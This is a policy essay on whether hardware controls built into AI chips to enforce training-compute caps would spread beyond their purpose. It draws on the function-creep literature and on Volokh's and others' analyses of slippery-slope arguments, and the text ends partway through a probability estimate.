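# Function creep in technical control systems and what it implies for rules on AI chips

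## AI chips and the rules that could be built into them

Function creep is the extension of a system to purposes it was not built for. People have long worried about it with wiretaps and website filters, and the same worry applies to a newer proposal to build a control into the chips that train artificial intelligence, which would report on the chips' use or limit it. One narrow aim of such a control is to stop anyone from training a very large AI model beyond an agreed limit. Whether the control would keep to that aim depends partly on what the chips do, what a rule can measure on them, and how much of the rule the chips themselves would carry out.

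### What the chips do

A data-centre AI chip is a processor designed to multiply and add large tables of numbers, performing many thousands of these operations in parallel. Many such chips descend from the graphics processor, or GPU. Policy papers most often mention the H100, from the American company NVIDIA. The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. During training, the chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next token (a fragment of text, usually a short word or part of one) with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens.

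A large training run would take one chip thousands of years, so developers divide the work among many chips. The few companies at the frontier typically use on the order of 100,000 or more H100s, which are advanced AI chips, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The chips have to keep exchanging results, so they are usually housed in one building or campus and connected by very fast links.

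That makes chips an attractive place to apply rules. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free and send them across a border unnoticed, whereas only one party can hold a given chip at a time. Very few firms can make the best chips. O'Gara and colleagues point to NVIDIA for design, TSMC of Taiwan for manufacture and the Dutch firm ASML for the machinery. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them could leave nearly all other computing unaffected. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) adds that large runs draw enough electricity to be noticed and that computation can be measured in units, unlike danger.

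The case for rules that rely on finding one big building full of chips is weaker than it was. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and joined by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but such rules will become less effective if the technique works for larger ones.

### Counting a training run

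The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The usual estimate for a whole training run is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The estimate leaves out some smaller calculations, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

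A training cap limits the total computation that may go into one model. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer plans to train a model of 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 60% of the cap. The developer could increase the training data to about 33 trillion tokens before reaching the cap. A model with twice as many parameters, trained on the original 20 trillion tokens, would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and exceed the cap.

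The time needed to perform 10^26 operations depends on the number of chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If it sustains 40% of that, a reasonable assumption, a single chip would need about 7,900 years. Ten thousand chips would need nine and a half months, and a hundred thousand would need 29 days.

Existing laws use numbers of this kind as triggers for reporting and other duties, not as caps. Ansari describes the two main examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures that developers supplied and included no technical means of checking them,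 which proposed chip mechanisms are meant to provide.

### Rules on who may receive a chip

The oldest kind of chip rule is a law about who may buy, receive or use a chip, and it requires no special features in the chip itself. Exporters and data-centre owners face penalties if they break it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs most American export controls, has applied such rules to advanced AI chips since October 2022 and has rewritten them several times.

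Its latest addition, which covers remote access, took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre, usually by renting them. A supplier now needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another listed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives that amount as 12,000,000 TPP.

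TPP, or total processing performance, is the BIS measure of a chip's computing power. It is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it handles shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

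TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, regardless of how its owner uses it, while a training cap limits the total calculation used to train one model. On the assumptions above, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The remote access rule therefore applies to customers who could not come near such a cap with those chips.

Laws of this sort are hard to enforce once a chip has been sold. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, neither exporters nor officials had any reliable way of knowing who held a chip after it left the country. The paper describes one reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped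 them to China.

### Software that reports

Reporting software is meant to supply the missing information without giving anyone the power to stop a chip. It relies on attestation, in which a device uses cryptography to prove its identity and what software it is running. Attestation uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

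NVIDIA describes how this works on its own products. Software on the server requests measurements of the chip's state. The chip signs them, using credentials that trace back to the manufacturer, and the server sends them to a checking service. The service compares them with the values NVIDIA recorded when it built that version of the chip's internal software, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered the software the check covers. It would show what the chip has been calculating only if the approved software included a trustworthy meter.

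Location checks use the same signatures. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it and replies, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because internet traffic takes detours. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

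Some of this is already in use. NVIDIA offers monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, and around the start of December 2026 it announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, firms whose business is renting out AI chips, would have to use the software so that US government auditors can check where the chips are. No US statute required this at the time. A pending bill, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

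Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may change little inside the chip. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department could therefore choose to let in-person audits satisfy the requirement.

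### Hardware that can refuse to run

A chip that enforces a rule goes a step further, because it would act without needing a court, an inspector or its owner's consent. For AI training, such enforcement is still a proposal. The general term "hardware-enabled mechanism" covers any function in or attached to an AI chip that reports on or limits the chip's use, so it includes some of the reporting tools.

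The simplest design for enforcing a rule is the offline licence. The chip needs a cryptographic licence to operate, and a meter deducts from the licence as the chip works. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another. Ansari describes a version in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, and notes that Intel already sells processor features that customers unlock in a similar way. In a second design, each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and refuses fast communication with more than a permitted number. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a version in which a regulator could change that number remotely.

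Neither can enforce a training cap without additional systems. A meter on a chip records only what that chip has done, but the cap applies to a model that 100,000 chips may have trained together over several months, perhaps with pauses and a change of data centre. Somebody has to add up the readings and establish that they belong to the same model, so a cap requires more information than a simple off-switch does.

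All these designs depend on firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and governs its parts. Manufacturers release firmware updates to fix faults, and each update carries the manufacturer's digital signature. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits and rejects any update without a valid one. This prevents thieves and saboteurs from installing their own firmware, but it also lets whoever holds the signing key decide which updates the chip will accept for as long as it is in use.

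CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) would make that power compulsory. It describes a security module on every high-performance AI chip that would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where required, it held a current licence. Owners could not stay on an old version to avoid a new restriction. The stated reason is sound, since a mechanism with a known flaw is worthless if users can decline the repair. But the same arrangement would let the authorities change the rule itself after the sale. CNAS presents this as a merit, because a software update could apply new export regulations to chips already in use.

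Signatures do not help if the owner can open the chip and rewire it. A secure enclosure addresses this with a physical housing that detects drilling, probing or opening and responds by erasing the secret keys or permanently disabling the chip. The proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put a second processor inside such a housing to check the chip's work against rules that authorised parties can update. A cheaper enclosure would only show signs of tampering, so inspectors would have to examine it in person.

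Many of the parts needed to build rules into AI chips are already on sale. The H100 has counters that record its operations, and it checks its own firmware when it starts. Intel (2026) lists attestation for several GPUs at once on the H100 and its successor, the B200, although a frontier run involves thousands. The counters were designed to find faults, though, and Ansari judges them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. He classes both tamper-resistant metering and built-in off-switches as needing research and development, meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototypes. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips would be in use. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denies that its present chips contain an off-switch and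 opposes adding one.

### What a training cap is for

A training cap is meant to stop anyone from training, without authorisation, a model powerful enough to do large-scale harm. It uses computation as a proxy for capability because models have tended to become more capable as developers train them with more computation. In October 2023, in a request reproduced by CNAS, BIS asked industry for a similar feature, hardware that could "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", and suggested that chips with it might be exempt from export controls.

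That stated purpose requires knowing only how much computation has gone into a model, which chips supplied it, and whether the total exceeds the authorised amount. There is no need to know what the finished model will output, who its customers are, or whose business it threatens.

Computation is an imperfect stand-in for capability, however, and its flaws create pressure to widen the rule. Better algorithms allow developers to reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed cap gradually becomes ineffective. CNAS similarly argues that export controls must keep growing in scope just to keep restricting the same capabilities. Developers can also stay below a cap by transferring abilities from a larger model into a smaller one, or by doing the computation when the model is in use instead of during training. Lowering the cap or counting these other kinds of computation would bring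 many more people under the rule, even though its purpose stayed the same.

Other extensions would change the purpose of the rules, though the boundary is not as clear as a numerical threshold implies. Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data, so a rule about the quantity of computing also depended on the type of data. O'Gara and colleagues list checks on training data for dangerous material among the possible uses of chip mechanisms. They also suggest that a chip company might use the mechanisms to enforce its own terms of service, for example against customers who link cheap gaming chips together to train AI. Such a customer could break the seller's terms while training a model thousands of times smaller than any cap would forbid.

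## What function creep is and how it differs from ordinary change

The Dutch legal scholar Koops reports in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that hundreds of publications a year used the term before anyone wrote a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". Most of the words in this definition narrow what counts as function creep.

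A data-processing system takes in information and acts on it. Examples include an electronic lock that checks cards against a list and a chip that meters its own work and stops when its licence runs out. A padlock is not a data-processing system, even if its owner starts using it for something new.

A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. Utrecht course notes on digital ethics, titled *function creep*, use a hammer as an example. A hammer can crush a skull, but its function is to hit nails, and using one to commit murder does not change that function.

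A change is transformative if it alters the kind of thing the system does, so a lock that merely checks twice as many cards has not been transformed. The change is imperceptible if it comes in steps so small that nobody notices the system acquiring a different purpose. US Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas thought Americans were losing their privacy this way. In a passage quoted in Fletcher's *Mal Fletcher comments on technology creep and it's consquences*, he wrote that each step might be "of little consequence" but that together the steps produced a society unlike any before it.

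"Contestable" means open to dispute, not necessarily wrong. In a longer abstract in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, Koops traces the concern partly to the change itself and partly to people's failure to acknowledge it as a change that needs discussion.

Function creep is the extension of a system beyond its original purpose through steps that each look small but together change what the system is for. Looser definitions are common. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, an article on automated background checks, defines it as "the unintended use of data for another purpose". That definition suits criminal records but suits technical controls less well, because a filter can begin to block a new kind of material without reusing any data.

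### Older ideas about creeping control

Writers on surveillance often credit the phrase "surveillance creep" to the American sociologist Gary Marx. *Technology and Social Control* (Marx, 2015) lists "the danger of the means determining, or becoming ends" among the hazards of enforcing rules by machine. The political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for a similar process, in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have, as when an organisation with a good tracking tool starts to find more things worth tracking.

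Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who thought function creep "all but irresistible" in databases. He reasoned that the techniques companies use to spot customers about to change phone provider also work for finding terrorists.

*Control Creep* (Innes, 2001) is about something larger than function creep, the expansion of the whole apparatus of social control into new parts of life in response to vague fears about security. A society that installed more and more controls, each kept to its purpose, would have control creep without function creep. Copying a system is also different from function creep. Marx notes that satellites and sensors developed for the military have spread to other institutions, but a system's function does not change because somebody else builds a similar one for other ends.

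### Four ways a system can extend

Marx warns that surveillance is growing both more intensive and more extensive, according to the entry *Marx, Gary T* in The SAGE Encyclopedia of Surveillance, Security, and Privacy (2018). Those two directions don't fully describe how a system that can also block or punish may expand. A control can extend to new targets (the people or conduct it acts against), collect new data, gain new users (those who may operate it or read its records), and impose new sanctions.

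In a hypothetical office building, the landlord installs a door-card system to keep outsiders out. Each card reader checks the card against a list, opens the door or leaves it shut, and records the card number and time. Only the security desk can read the records or edit the list.

Now suppose the desk starts blocking employees who owe parking fees. Only the targets have changed, because the readers record the same data, the same people run the system, and the penalty is still being refused entry. If the landlord instead fits readers on the inside of the doors, the system also records when people leave, which is new data even if the desk uses it only to look for intruders. If the landlord leaves the equipment alone but gives the police a login to search for the same intruders, the system has new users. If employees who lent a card to an outsider used to lose only the card, and the system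 now locks their computer accounts as well, it has a new sanction.

Of these four changes, only the one about parking fees clearly alters the system's purpose. The exit times, the police login and the harsher penalty still serve to keep outsiders out. An extension in one of the four dimensions is therefore a reason to look for function creep, but not proof of it. Such an extension may still make a later change of purpose easier. For example, once the system records departures as well as arrivals, it has all the data needed for a timesheet.

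Door records could gradually become a timesheet. A manager in a dispute with an employee asks the desk for one week of door records, and the desk agrees because the request is reasonable. Other managers make similar requests. To save time, the landlord gives the personnel department its own login. The department then asks for a weekly list of late arrivals, and payroll begins to deduct wages. The building now has a time clock, though nobody proposed installing one. Kornweitz gives much the same example in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, in which a company may start using its access system to track attendance or to check for face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

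Some changes matter without extending the system in any of the four dimensions. Naarttijärvi's *Function Creep, Altered Affordances, and Safeguard Rollbacks* treats the removal of safeguards as a separate problem. If the landlord used to delete door records after 30 days and now keeps them for five years, the system has no new targets, users or sanctions and collects no new kinds of data. But anyone with a login can now look up years of an employee's movements.

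### Changes that are not function creep

If the landlord had announced a time clock and consulted the staff before connecting the readers to payroll, the same equipment would be doing the same work. On Koops's account, that would be innovation, even if it were unpopular, because everyone could see that the system was getting a new purpose.

Mission creep concerns an organisation's goals. PEEP's *Technology and “Mission Creep”*, a teaching page from the University of Bristol, defines it as the expansion of a project or mission beyond its original goals. A security firm that takes on debt collection has widened its mission even if it buys no new equipment. In the office building, by contrast, checking attendance was always the personnel department's job, and only the door system's function changed.

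A thief who steals the desk's password and reads the records has abused the system without changing its proper activity. The remedy is better security rather than a debate about the system's purpose. But an abuse that everyone tolerates can become part of what the system is for, as might happen if the landlord learned that guards were looking up their former partners and let them continue.

Closing a loophole is harder to tell apart from creep because it also extends the system. If employees hold the door for strangers, for example, the landlord might install turnstiles that admit one person per card. The control then affects more people, but its purpose is still to keep outsiders out. A workable test is to state the original purpose without mentioning the equipment, then ask whether the conduct the extension catches would defeat that purpose. The turnstiles close a loophole because holding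 the door lets outsiders in. Extending the system to catch employees who arrive late would be creep, because lateness doesn't let outsiders in.

The test also works for a training cap. If a developer divides one training run among four subsidiaries, each below the limit, the resulting model still exceeds it, so a rule that adds the four together closes a loophole. A rule that stops a small model from running because of what it writes serves a different purpose, since it controls output rather than the size of training runs.

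The test works only if the purpose was recorded before the extension, in terms narrow enough to rule something out. If the landlord can declare afterwards that the cards were always for "good order in the building", lateness would count as a loophole too.

Legislation that openly extends a system also falls outside Koops's definition, since lawmakers can see the change and vote it down. But a company worried that a chip control will one day restrict ordinary customers would hardly be reassured if lawmakers properly voted for that restriction. The prediction that controls spread could therefore be right even if function creep in the strict sense were rare. In any historical case, whether the system spread is a separate question from whether the people who extended it admitted that they were changing its purpose.

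### Purpose limitation in data protection law

European law has a rule called purpose limitation that is aimed at function creep. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Door records that identify employees are personal data. Before using them to dock wages, the landlord and the employer would have to show that the new purpose was compatible with the original one of keeping outsiders out, or find another legal ground.

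The regulation allows some new uses. Organisations must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one, the context in which they collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use would affect the people concerned, and what safeguards exist. A new use that fails this test is still allowed with the person's consent, or under a law that meets certain conditions.

Kornweitz finds the principle weak in practice. It is often unclear what makes a purpose incompatible, and police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override the principle in the name of national security. Professional habits also work against it. The entry in Law Insider's *Function creep definition* treats function creep as a violation of "purpose binding", but adds that computer science aims to reuse code and that economists learn to exploit data for many purposes.

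Kornweitz describes a proposal by the legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou to build limits into police prediction software. The system would pause when a use might be incompatible with its original purpose and wait for a person to approve it. Kornweitz objects that pausing can itself do harm, for instance to someone who can't get documents from an office until the system runs. That is a fair objection to stopping automatically in every case, but it does not show that technical limits are useless.

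For controls on AI chips, a more serious gap is that the GDPR protects only personal data. A count of the operations a company's chips performed last month usually contains no information about an identifiable person. The purpose limitation rule would then not stop a regulator from using the count for an entirely new purpose, though the law that created the chip control could include a similar rule.

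### Hard cases for the definition

If a fire breaks out, the security desk might use the door records to tell the fire brigade who is still inside, and then make this standard practice because everyone approves. Koops's definition requires the change to be contestable, but nobody has to contest it, so popularity alone does not determine whether the practice is function creep. That depends on whether the new use changes what the system is for and whether people recognise the change. An emergency list mentioned in the staff handbook is a harmless addition. If the list grew, unannounced, into a live map of where everyone was, that would be function creep even if no one complained.

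Kornweitz gives his own example of welcome function creep. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that scored patients' health risks and found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because it used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so the researchers compared its scores with the race that patients had reported. Kornweitz regards this as repurposing the system, and so in effect as function creep. That stretches the term too far, because the researchers published what they had done and their study did not give the algorithm a new function.

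Function creep can escape notice even when parliament debates every step, if members never debate the overall change. For example, parliament might hold ten careful debates over ten years, each about adding one more category to a blocking list, and never discuss whether a list made for one kind of crime should become a general tool.

The definition is hardest to apply to an extension that the builders planned from the start but did not announce. It makes more sense to measure the change against the purpose they announced, because that is the one people accepted, and by that measure the extension is function creep. If the builders' private intention determined the system's proper activity instead, using the hidden function would not count as a change, and so would not be creep, which would reward concealment. Such an extension is also deception, and a review of the system's uses will not catch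 it if the owners lie about them.

### Whether "creep" assumes its conclusion

Koops lists slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness among the connotations of the word "creep". "Function creep" is a term of criticism, and using it implies, before any argument is made, that the original purpose was the right one and that moving away from it needs an excuse. But the original purpose may have been too narrow or simply a bad idea.

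Kornweitz takes the objection further by arguing that dominant interests decide what counts as a system's purpose, so any complaint about creep raises the question of who set the baseline. He also argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be adapted, and that repurposing is how these systems normally operate.

His main example is the UN's World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data firm with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would take them for informants and retaliate. The World Food Programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data. The possibility that the data would be used for something else put people at risk even though no function had changed.

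The example shows that a system's potential uses can do harm before anyone adopts them, which would also matter to a chip buyer who suspects a hidden off-switch. But if potential uses count as function creep, almost every system would qualify on the day it is switched on, and the term would no longer distinguish the landlord who gradually builds a time clock from the one who never does. Potential uses are better described as a risk of function creep. Koops's definition also doesn't require creep to be rare, since a normal change can still happen without the discussion it needed.

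Koops accepts that the term "function creep" is pejorative but defends it because people can use it to point out that a series of changes that looked like more of the same has turned the system into a different kind of system. They can also use it to call for the debate that didn't happen because the changes were gradual. According to Kornweitz, Koops wants the owners of a system to assess regularly how it functions. If they find creep, Koops thinks they should explain why the change fits the system's purpose and, if necessary, take steps to make it more acceptable.

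This argument justifies asking for a debate. It puts a modest burden on the owner, who knows most about the system, and it allows that the extension may be good. Critics still can't treat the label as proof that the extension is bad, and the argument has little force against an extension that people have already debated as a change of purpose. It also applies only to changes that have already happened. The claim that a control nobody has built yet is bound to creep is a slippery slope prediction and needs its own evidence.

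## When slippery slope arguments against building a control hold

A slippery slope argument is a case against a decision that may be harmless or even good in itself, on the grounds that it would make a later, worse decision more likely. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), calls the first decision A and the second B. Here A would be building a control into AI chips to enforce a training cap, and B might be using that control to shut out a foreign competitor. The argument works if A raises the probability of B by enough to matter, even if B isn't inevitable.

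Volokh argues that accepting A can lead to B even when the two are easy to tell apart, because the people who decide on B will be different people, or the same people in a different mix. A legislator who wants only A therefore has to ask where others will draw the line, and knowing that a line could be drawn doesn't help. This is his answer to what Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), call the automaton objection, which is that anyone who can tell A from B can accept the first and refuse the second, so the slippery slope argument seems to treat future decision-makers as machines that cannot say no.

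Rizzo and Whitman list two further objections. The first is that if A is likely to lead to B, then A was never acceptable. That is true, but people often judge a proposal without thinking about what it will lead to, and a slippery slope argument can correct that mistake. The second is that if people later choose B, it must look good to them then, so today's opinion of B shouldn't settle the matter. This objection is stronger, because a future government may learn of a danger that nobody sees now and have good reason to widen a chip rule. Still, the people deciding on A have only their present judgement, and those whom B would harm have no reason to ignore that harm because others will approve of it.

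### Logical, precedent and causal versions

In the logical version of the slippery slope argument, accepting A commits a person to B because no principled difference separates them. Philosophers call one form of it a sorites, after the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP is too large, the argument goes, then so is a run with one operation fewer, and so on down to a run on a hobbyist's laptop. The usual answer is to fix an arbitrary stopping point. A numerical cap works well for this because anyone who knows the size of a run can tell which side of the line it falls on. A ban on "dangerous models" would be much more vulnerable to this argument. In 1999 the legal scholar Eric Lode, like several other authors, traced the force of many slippery slope arguments to vague concepts and the fear of drawing arbitrary lines.

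The precedent version concerns people who reason from earlier decisions. Rizzo and Whitman's example is the village of Skokie, Illinois, which tried to stop a Nazi group from demonstrating in uniform. A federal appeals court struck down the village's ordinance, reasoning that if the law could forbid speech because it inflicted "psychic trauma", it might also forbid speech that caused anger, unrest or mere dispute. Frederick Schauer's 1985 article on slippery slopes dealt mainly with judges. He thought such claims always depend on imprecise language or on the limited understanding of whoever applies the rule later.

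Volokh disagrees with Schauer on that point, because A can lead to B even when everyone understands the difference between them. In this causal version, A makes B easier by changing costs, alliances or the available equipment. *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) denies that this is a distinct kind of argument and classes it with ordinary warnings about bad consequences. That classification may be right, but it doesn't affect whether someone should build the control. It does mean that a causal claim about chips needs the same evidence as any other forecast.

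### How one decision leads to another

Lowered cost is the mechanism that matters most for technical systems. Volokh imagines a city considering street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want plain cameras only, and 60% want cameras with face recognition and permanent recordings, but 30% of each pro-camera group would vote no because of the price. The full system gets 42% of the vote and fails, while plain cameras, which both groups support, get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the price is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about face recognition, but the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they most disliked.

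A first policy can make a later one easier in ways other than saving money. Volokh advises people to ask what information, tools, experience and legal powers a proposal would give the government, and what else those would make easier. A chip control could supply all four: a register of chip owners, a working lock, staff who know how to operate it and a statute that allows them to.

A first measure can also change people's attitudes to later ones. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers dialled from a telephone. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress considered giving the government a similar power over email addresses and web pages. According to Volokh, most people on both sides thought the telephone ruling was correct and argued only about whether a web page was like a telephone number. He thinks that people without the time to study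 a question reasonably treat existing law as evidence of what is right. In one survey he cites, support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when the interviewer mentioned that Congress had enacted them. Volokh expects the effect to be strongest on subjects that seem complicated and on which few people have firm views, and the regulation of AI chips meets both conditions.

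Small changes can escape notice. Volokh's example is a proposed ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few voters know anyone who owns one, and nobody claims that the ban alone would have much effect on gun rights or crime, so most people don't care. Journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh such step, and anyone who fights each one looks like an extremist. A committed minority can therefore win in small steps what it could never have won all at once. An update that altered one setting in a chip's firmware would attract even less attention than a minor bill.

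The fourth mechanism is a shift in political power. Volokh supposes that half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour it by 75% to 25%. The ban loses, with 52.5% against. If the legislature instead requires new buyers to take an expensive safety course, fewer people become owners, and their share of voters may eventually fall to 40%. The ban then wins with 53%, although opinion within each group has not changed. With chips, the shift would more likely come from a new enforcement agency, since Volokh observes that people who enforce a law tend to favour broadening it.

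He also describes a mechanism he had missed when he wrote an article in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could escape a fine by wearing floppy hats and sunglasses, which would create pressure to fine the car's owner, whoever was driving. A training cap similarly invites evasion, and people who were lukewarm about the cap might still support harsher measures because they dislike seeing a law flouted.

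These mechanisms can also make further controls less likely. Gun registration might energise gun owners to oppose confiscation, or work so badly that voters lose faith in gun control altogether. Volokh relies mostly on invented examples because, as he admits, it is very hard to show that one real law caused another. His catalogue is therefore a good guide to how a control might spread, but it contains almost nothing about how often that happens.

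### When people find the arguments convincing

People find some slippery slope arguments more convincing than others, though textbooks often list the form as a fallacy. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, gave sixty psychology students at Cardiff University four arguments each, on subjects ranging from voluntary euthanasia to postal deliveries at houses with vicious dogs. The versions differed in whether they described a likely or unlikely route from the first step to the final outcome, and in whether that outcome was very bad or moderately bad. The students rated how convincing each argument was from 0 to 10, and both a likelier route and a worse outcome raised the ratings. The same pattern follows from decision theory, which weighs an outcome by its probability multiplied by how bad it is.

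A second experiment tested whether such slopes have any basis in how people think. The students read about Finnish land that qualified for protection if it held an unusually high number of large animal species. Some learned that a site with 194 species qualified, and others learned that a site with 218 did. They then classified a new site with 179 species. Eleven of the 15 students in the first group thought it qualified, compared with none of the 15 in the second. Other students rated how convincing they found the argument that protecting the first site would lead to protecting the new one. Their average rating was 4 when the first site had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. The argument therefore seemed stronger in the case where people did extend the category to the new site.

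*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports later experiments which again found that a slope is more convincing when its two ends are more alike. A cap on enormous training runs and a rule about what a small chatbot may write are far apart, so it should be hard to convince people that the first would lead directly to the second. An intermediate rule, such as Executive Order 14110's separate threshold for models trained on biological data, could bridge that gap, as the 194-species site did.

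Students classifying imaginary Finnish land are in a very different position from legislators, and there is little evidence overall. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, identify only a few lines of empirical research on the psychology of slippery slopes. They also report that Haigh and colleagues found that the speaker's identity affects how persuasive an argument is, which is a reason not to confuse persuasive arguments with sound ones.

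The philosopher David Enoch, in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), argues that this confusion is a reason not to use slippery slope arguments at all. They assume that people are bad at keeping to distinctions, but if so, people will also fail to keep good slippery slope arguments apart from bad ones, and should give up both. Corner and Hahn (2007), in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*, reply that his argument fails on conceptual and empirical grounds. The Cardiff students, at least, distinguished a likely route from an unlikely one when the experimenters spelled it out, and spelling out the route is the best protection against the danger Enoch describes.

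### The argument about chips in four premises

An opponent of chip controls could set out the argument like this:

1. Cost: once someone has built the mechanism, turning it on new targets is cheap.
2. Motive: someone able to redirect it will want to.
3. Barrier: law, promises and design will not stop them.
4. Likeness: AI chips with built-in rules resemble earlier control systems in these respects.

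The cost premise holds better for some new targets than for others. Whoever issues the licences that keep chips running could refuse one to an unpopular customer at almost no expense, and a firmware update might be enough to lower a cap. But a meter that counts operations does not show whether a chip is running a chatbot or a weather forecast. Using it to police what a model writes would require new measurements and perhaps new hardware, which would cancel much of the saving from reusing the meter.

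The motive premise is plausible because many people might want something from such a mechanism, but they may lack the means to expand its use. A film studio might like chips to refuse to imitate its characters, but it would not hold the signing key. NVIDIA, which would probably hold the key for its own chips, opposes off-switches and could lose customers if buyers came to distrust those chips. A government could still order NVIDIA to expand the mechanism's use. Volokh suggests being more suspicious of a first step, A, when its supporters also want a later step, B. This test is relevant to CNAS, which counts the power to apply new export rules to chips already sold as an advantage.

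As for the barrier premise, a barrier can work without being unbreakable. It has to make B more trouble than it is worth, or more trouble than some other way of getting it. In the camera example, the city could buy cameras that don't work with face recognition. Laws can also be barriers. Volokh's main example was that gun registration might lead to confiscation, and he argued that a constitutional right to own guns would make modest gun laws easier to pass, because owners would have less to fear from them. Like most barriers, this one is useful but not permanent. *Slippery Slope June*, The Volokh Conspiracy's later serialisation of his article, adds that the Supreme Court held confiscation unconstitutional in 2008, but by five votes to four, so a later court might overrule the decision.

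The other three premises depend on the likeness premise for evidence. Nobody has yet enforced a training cap through chips, so any estimate of cost, motive or barriers has to come partly from the histories of website filters, wiretaps and similar systems. Chip controls could be harder to expand than a website filter, because they would restrict a few large companies with lawyers, whereas a filter acts on millions of people who may never notice it. They could also be easier to expand, because a government would need to pressure only a few manufacturers. The choice of cases can also determine the conclusion, since controls that spread are more memorable than controls that didn't.

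### What the probabilities come to

The first three premises can each be probable without making it very probable that the control will spread. Suppose there is an 80% chance that redirecting the mechanism is easy, an 80% chance that someone able to redirect it will want to if it is easy, and an 80% chance that the barriers fail if both are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

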